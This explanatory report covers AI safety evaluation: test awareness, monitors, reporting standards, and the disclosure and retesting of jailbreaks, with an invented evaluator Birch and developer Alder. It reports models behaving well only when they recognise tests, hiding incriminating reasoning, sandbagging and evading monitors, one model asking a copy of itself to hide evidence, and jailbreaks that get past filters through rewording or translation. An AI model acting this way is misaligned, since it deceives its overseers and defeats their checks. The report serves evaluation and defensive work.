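A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell tests from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding model is misaligned, meaning that it would sometimes deliberately write insecure code. If a misaligned model did this in 1% of tasks, it would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so passing would be excellent evidence of safety. But if a misaligned model could always tell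 a test from real use, it would pass every time, and the company's estimate should stay at 50%.

Most models are probably somewhere in between. If a misaligned model recognised half of the 1,000 tests and behaved well in those, passing would still lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to under 1%. If it recognised 95%, only 50 tests would provide evidence, and the probability would fall to about 38%. Moderate awareness therefore weakens the evidence much less than near-perfect awareness does, unless the model also behaves well whenever it merely suspects a test.

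### Muse Spark's public and internal tests

Apollo found more evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any model it had tested before, and Meta investigated whether this had affected Meta's own results. Meta used a classifier to search the model's reasoning for suspicion that it was being tested. The average rate of suspicion was 17.6% on six public benchmarks and 1.0% on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly.

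The public average gives a benchmark with 100 samples the same weight as one with 9,131. Without the largest benchmark, that average would be 19.8%. Pooling all the samples in Meta's table gives 9.9% for the public benchmarks and 1.2% for the internal tests. The gap is large either way. Meta suggests the model may have learned about the public benchmarks from discussions in its training data, or the internal scenarios may have seemed more realistic.

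Meta then compared samples in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. In one benchmark, the model correctly declined to answer questions that lacked necessary information 82% of the time when it mentioned a test and 57% when it didn't. When it mentioned a test, it also invented details about missing images less often (14% against 32%) and was slightly better at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Meta found significant differences on these three evaluations out of 20. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model.

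Written awareness can't have raised the first score by much. The model mentioned a test in 8.5% of those samples, so the overall score was about 59% instead of 57%. Meta also warns that something else could explain the difference. For example, an obviously unanswerable question is both easy to decline and likely to look like a test. Still, reporting both scores, as Meta did, is a good way to qualify a result, and Birch could do the same with its own tests.

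### Awareness that the model doesn't write down

Meta's classifier could count only what the model wrote, but signs of a test can influence a model's answer even if it doesn't mention them. If that happened in some of the samples Meta classed as unaware, the real effect on the scores would be larger than 2 percentage points.

O'Brien cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed that awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anyone who looked only at the disclosure rate would have concluded that awareness was falling. The gap between 80% and 2.3% doesn't measure deliberate concealment, however, since a model may have no reason to mention what it has noticed.

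Training a model not to write about tests could make this problem worse, because the model might learn to leave out the words without changing its behaviour. METR applies similar reasoning to misbehaviour in general. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If a later model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

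A clean reasoning trace is weaker evidence than it was in April 2026. That month, OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 could follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. The model succeeded only 0.2% of the time when the reasoning was 50,000 characters long, which OpenAI took as a reason to trust its monitoring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra controls its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write anything incriminating. Astra could also sandbag without getting caught when testers told it to. These results don't show that Astra hides anything when nobody asks it to.

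### Making tests harder to recognise

The obvious remedy is to make the test more realistic. This takes more work than it used to, and even true details can seem implausible to a model. Hobbhahn describes a test in which Apollo wanted to tell OpenAI's o4-mini something about its successor. The model did not accept that a model called o4 or o5 could exist, so Apollo had to change the whole scenario to make it plausible. Hobbhahn worries that any such fix might only make a model's awareness of being tested less visible. If Birch rewrites a scenario until the model stops mentioning tests, the model may still be aware that it is being tested.

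A model can't have practised on a test that was built after its training ended. OpenAI built several of its alignment tests after Astra had finished training. One measures whether a model tries to get around a block after a second model rejects a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. But a model can still recognise a new test as a test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that readers should interpret the absence of failures alongside its findings on test awareness.

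A second remedy is to build tests from real use. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took records of its own staff's coding work with AI agents, cut each one off partway through and had the new model continue from there. The model had no access to the real systems, so a simulator generated the responses from outside tools. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to tell the original record from the simulated one, it chose the original 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. That is good evidence that the simulations were realistic, although GPT-5.5 might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed.

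OpenAI repeated the exercise for Astra with more than 54,000 tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and Astra writes less incriminating reasoning, so some of the difference could come from Astra writing less about what it was doing. OpenAI could check this by recounting the flags with a monitor that sees only actions. Forkast reports that, according to the system card, Astra is easier to monitor from its actions alone than GPT-5.6 Sol.

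Replayed work also has limits. People gave these tasks to earlier models, and OpenAI's staff don't use agents the way the public does. Evaluators can estimate part of the error by replaying the old model as well and comparing the result with what it actually did. When OpenAI did this with ordinary ChatGPT conversations, it found that some of its estimates were significantly biased.

Reading a model's internal activity is the most direct way to look for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't write down. Anthropic found internal features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content, then suppressed them while the model took alignment tests. Hobbhahn reports that with some of these features suppressed, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if awareness had been restraining it. He cautions that the cause isn't settled, and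 suppressing a feature related to suspicion might also make a model less careful in general. There is better evidence that replaying real work makes a test realistic, but a replay can't show whether the model has silently recognised it, so a developer should ideally use both methods. Outside evaluators need the developer's help to use either method.

The last remedy is to keep monitoring the model after release, when users' requests are real. O'Brien recommends this because a model's awareness of being tested makes earlier tests less reliable, but cites a NIST report that found monitoring methods are still immature. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, but Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

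Monitors may also underrate misbehaviour that their instructions don't describe. OpenAI tested this before releasing GPT-5.5 by removing the description of each kind of misbehaviour in turn from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a medium rating, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed cases with the two highest ratings, so they would probably have missed many of the others. If Alder offers its monitoring as a reason to accept a doubtful test result, Birch should ask who reads the medium-rated cases.

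## What an evaluation report must contain

Birch found that Alder's model, with its filters off, solved between 45% and 71% of the attack tasks, and it can explain why the range is so wide. It now has to report this to readers who weren't involved in the evaluation and who have different decisions to make.

Alder's release team needs the transcripts to decide what to fix and whether to release the model. A government institute has to decide whether to warn the people who defend important networks. A hospital that wants to use the model needs to know whether Birch tested anything like the hospital's set-up. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, distinguishes between asking a model each question once and rephrasing each question in hundreds of ways, as someone attempting a jailbreak would. Birch has to state which kind of test it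 ran, because the hospital may care mostly about the first kind and the institute about the second.

Some readers have no technical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that insurers, certifiers and people checking compliance with regulations increasingly rely on evaluation results. An insurer who sees only Birch's original score of 60% cannot tell that 12 of the 60 successes were shortcuts.

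### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is a detailed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. They argue that developers' reports look like scientific papers but often omit basic details of method. *EvalCards* (2025) makes a similar criticism, based on case studies of recent model releases.

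Even a small omission from a report can mislead readers. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. OpenAI disclosed the change. If it hadn't, readers could have compared o3's score with published scores without knowing that the tests were different.

For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting a minimum and a full point if it also meets further requirements. A report that misses the minimum earns nothing. For the margin of error, the minimum is a suitable measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval or a standard error, and a full point also requires the number of runs. A report that gives only the number of runs therefore earns nothing for this criterion.

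This table shows one criterion from each category. The wording is invented for an imaginary test of whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work.

| Category | Criterion | Inadequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | Which scores would show that the model has or lacks the skill | "The score does not suggest a serious risk." | "Before the test, we decided that a score below 40%, the average for biology students, would be strong evidence that the model lacks this skill. A higher score would call for more tests." |
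| Test construction, grading and scoring (9) | Whether anyone checked the automated grader | "A language model graded the answers." | "Three virologists with doctorates regraded a random 200 of the 2,000 answers. Their agreement with the automated grader had a Cohen's kappa of 0.78." |
| Elicitation (3) | Which safeguards were on, and how hard the testers tried to get past them | "We tested the model with appropriate safeguards." | "The filters were off, but the model kept its refusal training. It refused 14 of 120 questions. Two people spent 30 hours on those 14 and got answers to nine." |
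| Model performance (3) | Margin of error and number of runs | "The model scored 52%." | "The model averaged 52% over ten full runs (95% confidence interval 47% to 57%)." |
| Baseline performance (5) | Who the human comparison group were | "The model is below expert level." | "Twelve virologists with doctorates took the test. We recruited them through one professional society, so most of them work in Britain." |
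| Interpretation of results (5) | What would have changed the conclusion | "Overall, the results support release." | "We would have rated the risk as high if the model had matched the experts on two of our three tests. We sent this rule to a government institute before testing." |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply to human graders and three to automated ones. A test with an automated grader and a human comparison group has to meet 23.

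The last category includes questions that developers rarely volunteer to answer. A report must state how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, whether there was notable disagreement about what they meant, and how much better the model might perform in three to six months as people learn to use it. Answering these questions takes little work, but it is hard to do well if the evaluation was rushed.

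Only information in the report itself counts. If a test's designers published the human scores in their own paper and Alder doesn't repeat them, Alder gets no credit. This is reasonable, since few readers will search several documents to find out whether 52% is a good score. When an outside evaluator did the work, McCaslin and colleagues want that evaluator to fill in the parts it knows best, so Birch would describe how it built and graded the test, and Alder would explain its release decision.

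McCaslin and colleagues tried the scoring on several real reports, and had five people grade two of them using a draft of the scoring to check whether its wording was clear. But the graded report they show is a stylised example rather than a named system card.

A high STREAM score doesn't mean that a model is safe or even that the test was good. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test as long as the report gives readers enough information to recognise the bad design.

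### OpenAI's shorter list

OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations lists six things a report should give: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for problems such as reward hacking. The system includes the model and its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. OpenAI wrote the list with AI agents in mind and allows exceptions for security and confidentiality.

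The two lists overlap less than one might expect.

| Does the list ask for this? | STREAM | OpenAI's list |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison group | Yes, or a reason for not having one | No |
| Margin of error | Yes | No |
| How graders worked and how often they agreed | Yes | No |
| What result would have changed the conclusion | Yes | No |
| Whether the test compares models, estimates a capability ceiling or attacks safeguards | No | Yes |
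| Expected cost per success | No | Yes, where it applies |
| Effect of refusals | Yes | Yes |
| Checks for reward hacking, contamination and sandbagging | No | Yes |
| Who paid the evaluator | No | No |

Most of the differences come from the kind of test each list was written for. A model has few chances to cheat on a multiple-choice exam but many when it acts as an agent with tools. But agent evaluations need a margin of error as much as exams do, and OpenAI has no obvious reason to leave it off the list.

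Both lists omit funding, which was the missing fact when OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score. STREAM does include the affiliations of the people who wrote and graded a test, which would reveal some ties. ISED goes further by listing potential conflicts of interest among the few things every evaluator should report.

A red team can't rely on either list alone. McCaslin and colleagues wrote theirs for benchmarks and warn that it isn't sufficient for red-teaming. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, also excludes red-teaming and agent evaluations from its best-practice document. OpenAI's list covers attacks on safeguards, but it doesn't include how many different strategies the testers tried or which harms, languages and products they didn't test. Birch should add both, because a report of no problems means little without them.

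### What NIST's drafts ask for

NIST's January 2026 guidance leaves much the same gap. The draft described in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* has a section on analysing and reporting results but covers only automated benchmarks. NIST expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

A companion publication, NIST's *New Report*, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark scores can hide assumptions, mix up different meanings of performance and misstate the uncertainty. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may not be any better. If a report gives only the two scores, readers may rank the models anyway.

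*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the draft most relevant to system cards, came out in July and provides a template for describing a model to the public. The template's field for third-party evaluation can include who the evaluator was, what access they had and the scope of the work. The field is optional, so a developer could follow the template without mentioning that an outsider had tested the model.

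The template also defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the filters around it. Birch's first job for Alder was mostly an attack on those filters, so its findings would not fit the template without some adaptation. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge this limit and explain that practices for documenting whole systems are less mature. They intend the template for voluntary use, and NIST plans to submit it to a standards committee that may change it. Even so, attackers face the system around the model, and readers can't learn much about safeguards from a standard that leaves that system out.

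### Alternatives to silence

Birch can't publish everything. *No Safety Without Standards* (Lee, 2024) says that published red-team results help outsiders hold developers to account but may also show attackers how to exploit a model. ISED adds that publishing a test set can contaminate the scores of later models.

Most of what belongs in a report is harmless to publish. No attacker benefits from learning how often two graders agreed or how many days the safety team had to read the results. Evaluators may need to withhold the text of a jailbreak, but they should still report how many hours it took to find.

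The simplest alternative to silently omitting the remaining sensitive material is a labelled redaction. If Birch's jailbreak still works on the released model, Birch could replace the description with a note that it has removed three pages on the wording of the attack because Alder has not yet fixed the weakness. Readers then know that something is missing, roughly how much, and why. McCaslin and colleagues do this in a sample exam answer, keeping the headings and labelling the place where they removed about 600 words of laboratory steps. Whether Birch may add such labels depends on its contract.

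The stated reason for withholding information matters because the guides differ on which reasons are acceptable. ISED allows developers to withhold information that could enable misuse, threaten safety in other ways, or compromise the test itself. STREAM also lets them withhold proprietary methods. Readers might accept the omission of details about a pathogen but be less willing to accept one that only keeps information from competitors.

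Summary statistics can replace much of the removed text. Birch can report that the jailbreak worked on 31 of 40 requests and how severe the answers were, without printing any of them. ISED also suggests synthetic examples, which show readers what the questions were like without revealing a real one.

With a test set, Birch can publish some questions and keep the rest secret. If a later model does much better on the published questions than on equally hard secret ones, it has probably seen the published ones. ISED thinks evaluators need to keep a large proportion secret, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

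A sealed version of the report lets its recipients act on the details. ISED describes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the developer, which may need the full attack to fix the weakness. Lee wanted developers to send red-team results to a central body, along with records of how they had responded. That body could compare reports across developers, which no single developer can do, but other readers would benefit only if it shared something publicly.

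Under STREAM, a developer loses no credit for withholding sensitive details if it gives them to an independent third party and includes that party's statement in the report. The statement has to be specific about what the reviewer read and found. For example, the reviewer could state that she read all 31 successful answers, that 29 contained working code, and that the public summary described them fairly. "An independent expert reviewed the withheld material" is too vague, because it could mean that someone skimmed it. The reviewer also needs to be free to write that the summary is misleading.

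Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that a developer that can't publish a dataset still describe the characteristics readers are likely to need, but only as far as this is consistent with the developer's objectives. That condition lets a developer withhold the description by deciding that it conflicts with those objectives.

### OpenAI's account of AISI's test

Many people learn about an evaluator's work only from the developer's summary. A short summary can be fair if it keeps whatever would change a reader's conclusions. For example, OpenAI's playbook reports that GPT-5.5 kept answering correctly in Apollo's sandbagging test, but also that the model's reasoning often showed signs that it recognised the test. Reporting only the correct answers would have made the result seem much more reassuring than it was.

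The playbook's account of AISI's attack on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards is less complete. The table grades only that account, using items from both lists and a few others that red-teaming needs. OpenAI was using the test to make a point about harnesses, so it had no reason to include everything, and AISI's own report may well contain items marked as missing.

| Item | What OpenAI's account gives | Grade |
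|---|---|---|
| Claim | A test of cyber safeguards against experts, with no stated requirement for the safeguards to meet | Partly |
| Requests | Malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied, but not how many or how varied | Partly |
| System tested | GPT-5.5, but not which checkpoint or which safeguards were on | Partly |
| Attack method | A custom harness, made with OpenAI's own Codex, that reused the jailbreak from turn to turn | Reported |
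| Budget | No hours, attempts or cost | Missing |
| Result | The jailbreak worked across the supplied requests, including in agent tasks with many turns, but there is no success rate | Partly |
| Grading | Nothing on who judged the answers, or how | Missing |
| Comparison | Nothing on how the model answered the same requests without the jailbreak | Missing |
| Validity checks | None described for this test | Missing |
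| Retest | Nothing on whether OpenAI fixed the weakness | Missing |
| Ties | Nothing on the terms between AISI and OpenAI | Missing |

Some of the facts missing from the playbook are public in OpenAI's other statements and in Transformer's reporting, and adding them changes the playbook's account.

| Line in the playbook | What the other accounts add |
|---|---|
| AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak | It took them six hours |
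| The jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5 | It worked on safeguards that OpenAI later changed |
| No mention of a fix | OpenAI reported a fix, but AISI could not properly check the final version |

A reader who saw only the playbook might conclude that the released model was still open to this attack, and one who saw only OpenAI's statement might conclude that AISI had confirmed the fix. The evidence supports neither conclusion, which is a good argument for STREAM's rule that everything belongs in one document.

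The playbook's account shows at most that experts with a custom harness bypassed the cyber safeguards on a version of GPT-5.5 for the requests OpenAI had supplied. The word "universal" covers only those requests, so its significance depends on how varied they were. The account doesn't support claims about novices, the cost of an attack or the version now on sale.

The account supports even this limited conclusion only because the attack worked. If AISI had found nothing, an account with the same gaps would have been almost worthless as evidence.

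## Disclosing, fixing and retesting known weaknesses

Birch's jailbreak worked on 31 of 40 requests, and it still worked on three after Alder retrained a filter. Alder then released a version of the model that Birch had not tested, so nobody outside Alder knows whether the jailbreak works on that version. The jailbreak is still a known weakness, meaning a failure that testers have found and reported to the developer, whether or not the developer has fixed it.

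### From discovery to closure

Birch first has to record the attack so that Alder can repeat it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the user's location (because laws differ) and how the user reached the model, such as through a website, direct programming access or another company's product. Most of the reporting forms have a field for only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

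Birch should also record how often the attack works. If a jailbreak succeeds in 20% of attempts and Alder's engineer tries it three times, there is a 51% chance (0.8³) that all three fail. The engineer might then close a genuine report as impossible to reproduce. If Birch writes that the attack worked in 8 of 40 attempts, the engineer knows to keep trying.

Next, Birch rates the severity so that Alder knows what to fix first. The rating should reflect what a successful attacker gets, how often the attack works, what it costs and how many products it affects. A jailbreak that works 2% of the time may deserve a higher rating than one that works 78% of the time, if the first gives real help with a biological weapon and the second produces code that any antivirus program would catch. People who handle such reports told Longpre and colleagues that they also need to know whether the reporter has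 already published the flaw or is about to. This question appears on only two of the forms, Google's and the one from the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software vulnerabilities for decades.

A report should never include sexual images of children, because possessing or sending them can be a crime, even if they are synthetic and a researcher has them only as proof of a flaw. FLARE-AI, the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues built, asks about such material at the start and, if there is any, directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

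Birch and Alder should agree on a publication date early, because a deadline gives Alder a reason to hurry. Research that Longpre and colleagues cite found that disclosure by outsiders has made companies release software patches much faster. Some AI fixes take only days. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity told OpenAI on 4 June 2026 about a weakness involving its agents, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. Retraining usually takes longer than changing a filter, so the date should depend on the kind of fix. If Alder misses the deadline, Birch can disclose that the weakness exists and how severe it is without describing the attack.

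Once Alder has documented the fix, Birch retests it on the version that Alder plans to release, and both publish any weaknesses that remain. Developers and evaluators often skip the retest. For example, METR and Redwood Research had not verified OpenAI's fixes to its monitoring system when they published the summary of their pilot.

### Why a fix is hard to confirm

A software engineer can often confirm a fix by repeating the steps that triggered the bug. This is less reliable with a language model because the same attack can succeed on some attempts and fail on others, and a fix may only make it succeed less often.

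If an attack worked half the time before the fix, there would be only a 3% chance of five failures in a row if the fix had done nothing. Five failures in a row are therefore enough to show that the fix did something, but not that the attack has stopped working. For an attack that originally worked 2% of the time, Birch would need 149 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all.

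A fix may also cover only the wording that Birch reported. A filter trained on examples of one English jailbreak may learn its phrasing and miss the trick behind it. Repeating the same 40 requests can't reveal this. With invented numbers, a wider retest of Alder's filter might have looked like this:

| Test | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak, original 40 requests | 31 succeeded | 3 succeeded |
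| Original jailbreak, 40 new requests | 30 succeeded | 5 succeeded |
| Same trick in different words, original 40 requests | 29 succeeded | 17 succeeded |
| Same trick in Indonesian, original 40 requests | 26 succeeded | 24 succeeded |
| 40 harmless questions about protecting a network | 1 refused | 9 refused |

Alder is further from solving the problem than the first two rows suggest. Rewording the jailbreak restores much of its power, and the Indonesian version works about as well as before. The last row shows that the filter now also blocks many legitimate questions, which could lead Alder to loosen it later. Birch has to collect the "before" figures while it still has access to the old version.

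Alder can also change its filters or its model without changing the product's name. A researcher who finds that an attack has stopped working may not know whether Alder fixed the weakness, and a later update could make the attack work again. So Alder should keep every reported attack in a private test set and run them all before each update.

Even a complete fix closes only one route around a system's safeguards. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (December 2025) covered AISI's finding that every system it had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

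### When other models have the same flaw

Unlike most software bugs, a jailbreak can work on products from companies that share no code, as happened with models in the Gray Swan competition. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, so whoever finds the flaw has to contact each company separately. The reporting forms range from 7 fields on one of OpenAI's to 53 on one from the US research organisation MITRE.

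FLARE-AI builds on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, which covered flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and shared disclosure. Both papers define a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviours that allow violations of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A reporter therefore doesn't need to show that an attacker was involved or that harm has already happened.

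The new form has up to about 30 fields, six of them required. It suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter can send one report to several developers, coordination centres and public databases at once. By default the system keeps no copy, because a central store of unfixed flaws would be an obvious target for attackers. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form leads to more reports or better coordination.

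Shared disclosure makes it harder to choose a publication date. Suppose Alder fixes the jailbreak in five days and a rival needs forty. If Birch publishes on day ten, it puts the rival's users at risk, but if it waits for the slowest company, that company can delay publication indefinitely. A final date that applies to everyone is a reasonable compromise. Birch also needs a contract that allows it to warn other developers, since a strict confidentiality clause would let Alder decide whether they are warned.

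### Legal protection and bounties

Birch has Alder's permission to attack the model and knows whom to call, but an independent researcher may have neither permission nor a contact. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it, but researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

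A safe harbour protects researchers from legal action if they test in good faith and responsibly report what they find. Without one, someone who breaks a developer's terms of use to demonstrate a jailbreak could lose their account or face a lawsuit. US copyright law has exemptions for security research, but Longpre and colleagues describe them as limited.

Bounty programmes are the natural place to look for such protection because they usually define good-faith research. A researcher should check that the protection covers the planned test, because a programme may exclude jailbreaks. According to Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all run bounty programmes that cover AI. OpenAI's focuses on security flaws in ChatGPT and its API. Google divides prompt attacks into four categories and accepts three of them, with a separate channel for harmful content. Anthropic's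 model safety programme is closest to what a red-teamer needs, but it was invitation-only when it launched in 2024.

Only three of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared allow anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure. Anonymity may matter to someone who fears retaliation, but an academic who needs to publish will care more about public disclosure.

British agencies want developers to expand these programmes. In *From bugs to bypasses*, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre considered how far cybersecurity disclosure practices could help with AI safeguards. They thought the bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched could be useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that they also suggested principles for running bounty and disclosure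 programmes for safeguard bypasses.

A developer may still reply that the reported behaviour isn't a flaw. At the DEF CON conference in 2024, the organisers of one exercise prepared for this by giving participants a written description of the model's intended purpose and scope. An independent panel then settled disputes about the reports. Alder could do the same with its bounty, so that the company wouldn't be the only one deciding which reports earn a reward.

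### Two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent can use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. In July 2025, after OpenAI released it, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new security vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that a sophisticated attacker could, under some circumstances, have taken control of the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonated the user on other websites the user was logged in to.

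CAISI initially thought the product's other protections made both vulnerabilities useless to attackers. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had only rated each vulnerability separately, OpenAI might have given them a low priority. Birch should therefore revisit its severity ratings whenever it finds a new weakness that an attacker could combine with an old one.

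OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report, which is impressively fast, especially for a product already in use. But OpenAI's account doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so the one day is how long it took until OpenAI considered the problem fixed. Because the original attack had a 50% success rate, CAISI would have needed only a few attempts to check that it had become less effective.

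OpenAI's work with AISI on biological misuse, which began in May 2025, did include repeated retesting. AISI attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI attacked again. The two teams met roughly every week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It also began testing its monitors on a set of universal jailbreaks that AISI had found, the kind of private test set Alder needs.

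OpenAI reports that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts triggered so many moderation flags that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing.

### The jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards

While testing GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak. OpenAI then made what its system card calls "several updates to the safeguard stack", without describing them. AISI could not verify the final configuration because the version OpenAI had provided was misconfigured.

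The system card also states that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from OpenAI's external red-teaming campaigns. This statement is in a different section from AISI's test and refers only to "these campaigns", so it doesn't clearly cover AISI's jailbreak. OpenAI may well have tested that attack too, but the card doesn't show whether it did, how many times it tried or whether it varied the wording.

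Transformer objected that evaluators' work has limited value if they can't verify the final safeguards and the company doesn't have to listen to them. Supplying a corrected version and waiting for AISI to rerun its existing attack would probably have taken OpenAI little time and effort compared with the original search.

### What developers publicly did about 179 findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026 by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and two colleagues, gives figures on responses to many evaluations. The researchers collected reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations and looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on them.

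| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response | 154 (86.0%) |

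The study used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a credible hazard. This is sensible because it makes it harder for a developer to dismiss the findings as risks it never promised to address.

The study counts a company's response only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation and explicitly linked it to the finding. The mitigation could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. If Alder retrains a filter because of Birch's report but never announces the change, or announces it without mentioning Birch, the finding counts as having no response. A published argument that the finding was wrong wouldn't seem to count either, since it isn't a mitigation.

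The share of weaknesses that developers left unfixed may therefore be lower than 86.0%. If they had fixed half of the 154 without announcing it, the unfixed share would be 77 ÷ 179, or 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the true number. Some fixes may also have needed more time, since the study was published less than four months after the latest findings.

The result still shows a serious problem with how developers communicate. They often cite outside testing as a reason to trust a release, but outsiders can't connect most of the serious findings to any improvement. Naming the finding and the type of fix would rarely help an attacker and would take little work, so a developer that has fixed most of its known weaknesses could easily improve its record.

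Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one of those cases involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal rules for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. No developer appears to have replied publicly to the study. A useful reply would list the 154 findings, with the date of each fix or the reason for not making one.

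### An entry for a public list

Such a list should be public, but not everyone needs the same details. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests giving the full findings to the developer and to the body that oversees evaluators. A company that uses the model would receive the findings about its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. Anonymous summaries of many evaluations would support public reporting. A hospital that uses Alder's model could then learn that the jailbreak works in its own set-up without seeing the prompts.

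The public entry should include Alder's response as well as Birch's finding. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that detailed reports help readers judge whether a developer's proposed actions are adequate, but are also more likely to expose vulnerabilities. It recommends that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, which would also be a reasonable schedule for updating a list of known weaknesses.

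*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes a public collection of AI agent failures that offers a partial model. Its entries separate harm that has happened from attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. They include source links, a confidence label and a history of corrections, but no new attack code. Adding the results of fixes and retests gives an entry like this one for Birch's jailbreak, with invented dates and the figures from the wider retest:

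| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weakness | Universal jailbreak of the cyber safeguards |
| Product surface | Direct programming access; chat app and coding agent not tested |
| Route | Text typed by the user, using a false pretext |
| Severity | High, because it produces working code for network break-ins |
| Evidence | Demonstrated in tests; no known use by attackers |
| Confidence | High; two testers ran the code from every counted success |
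| Version and result | Pre-release checkpoint with most filters on; 31 of 40 requests |
| Found and reported | By Birch on 9 March; reported to Alder on 10 March |
| Developer's response | Alder retrained one filter on 17 March because of this report |
| Retest | By Birch on 20 March: 3 of 40 original requests, 17 of 40 reworded, 24 of 40 in Indonesian |
| Side effects | Refusals of harmless questions rose from 1 in 40 to 9 in 40 |
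| Released version | Not retested |
| Other developers | Birch warned three on 24 March; one has confirmed a fix |
| Withheld | Prompts and answers, which Alder and a government institute hold |
| Status | Open; next update due on 30 June |
| Corrections | 12 March: reduced the original count from 36 to 31 after running the code |

The status stays "open" until an outside evaluator tests the released version and finds that the reworded and translated attacks fail often enough to meet a target Alder and Birch set beforehand. If Alder does the retest itself, the entry can change to "developer reports fixed". An update that brings the jailbreak back should reopen the same entry, so readers can see the earlier fix didn't last.

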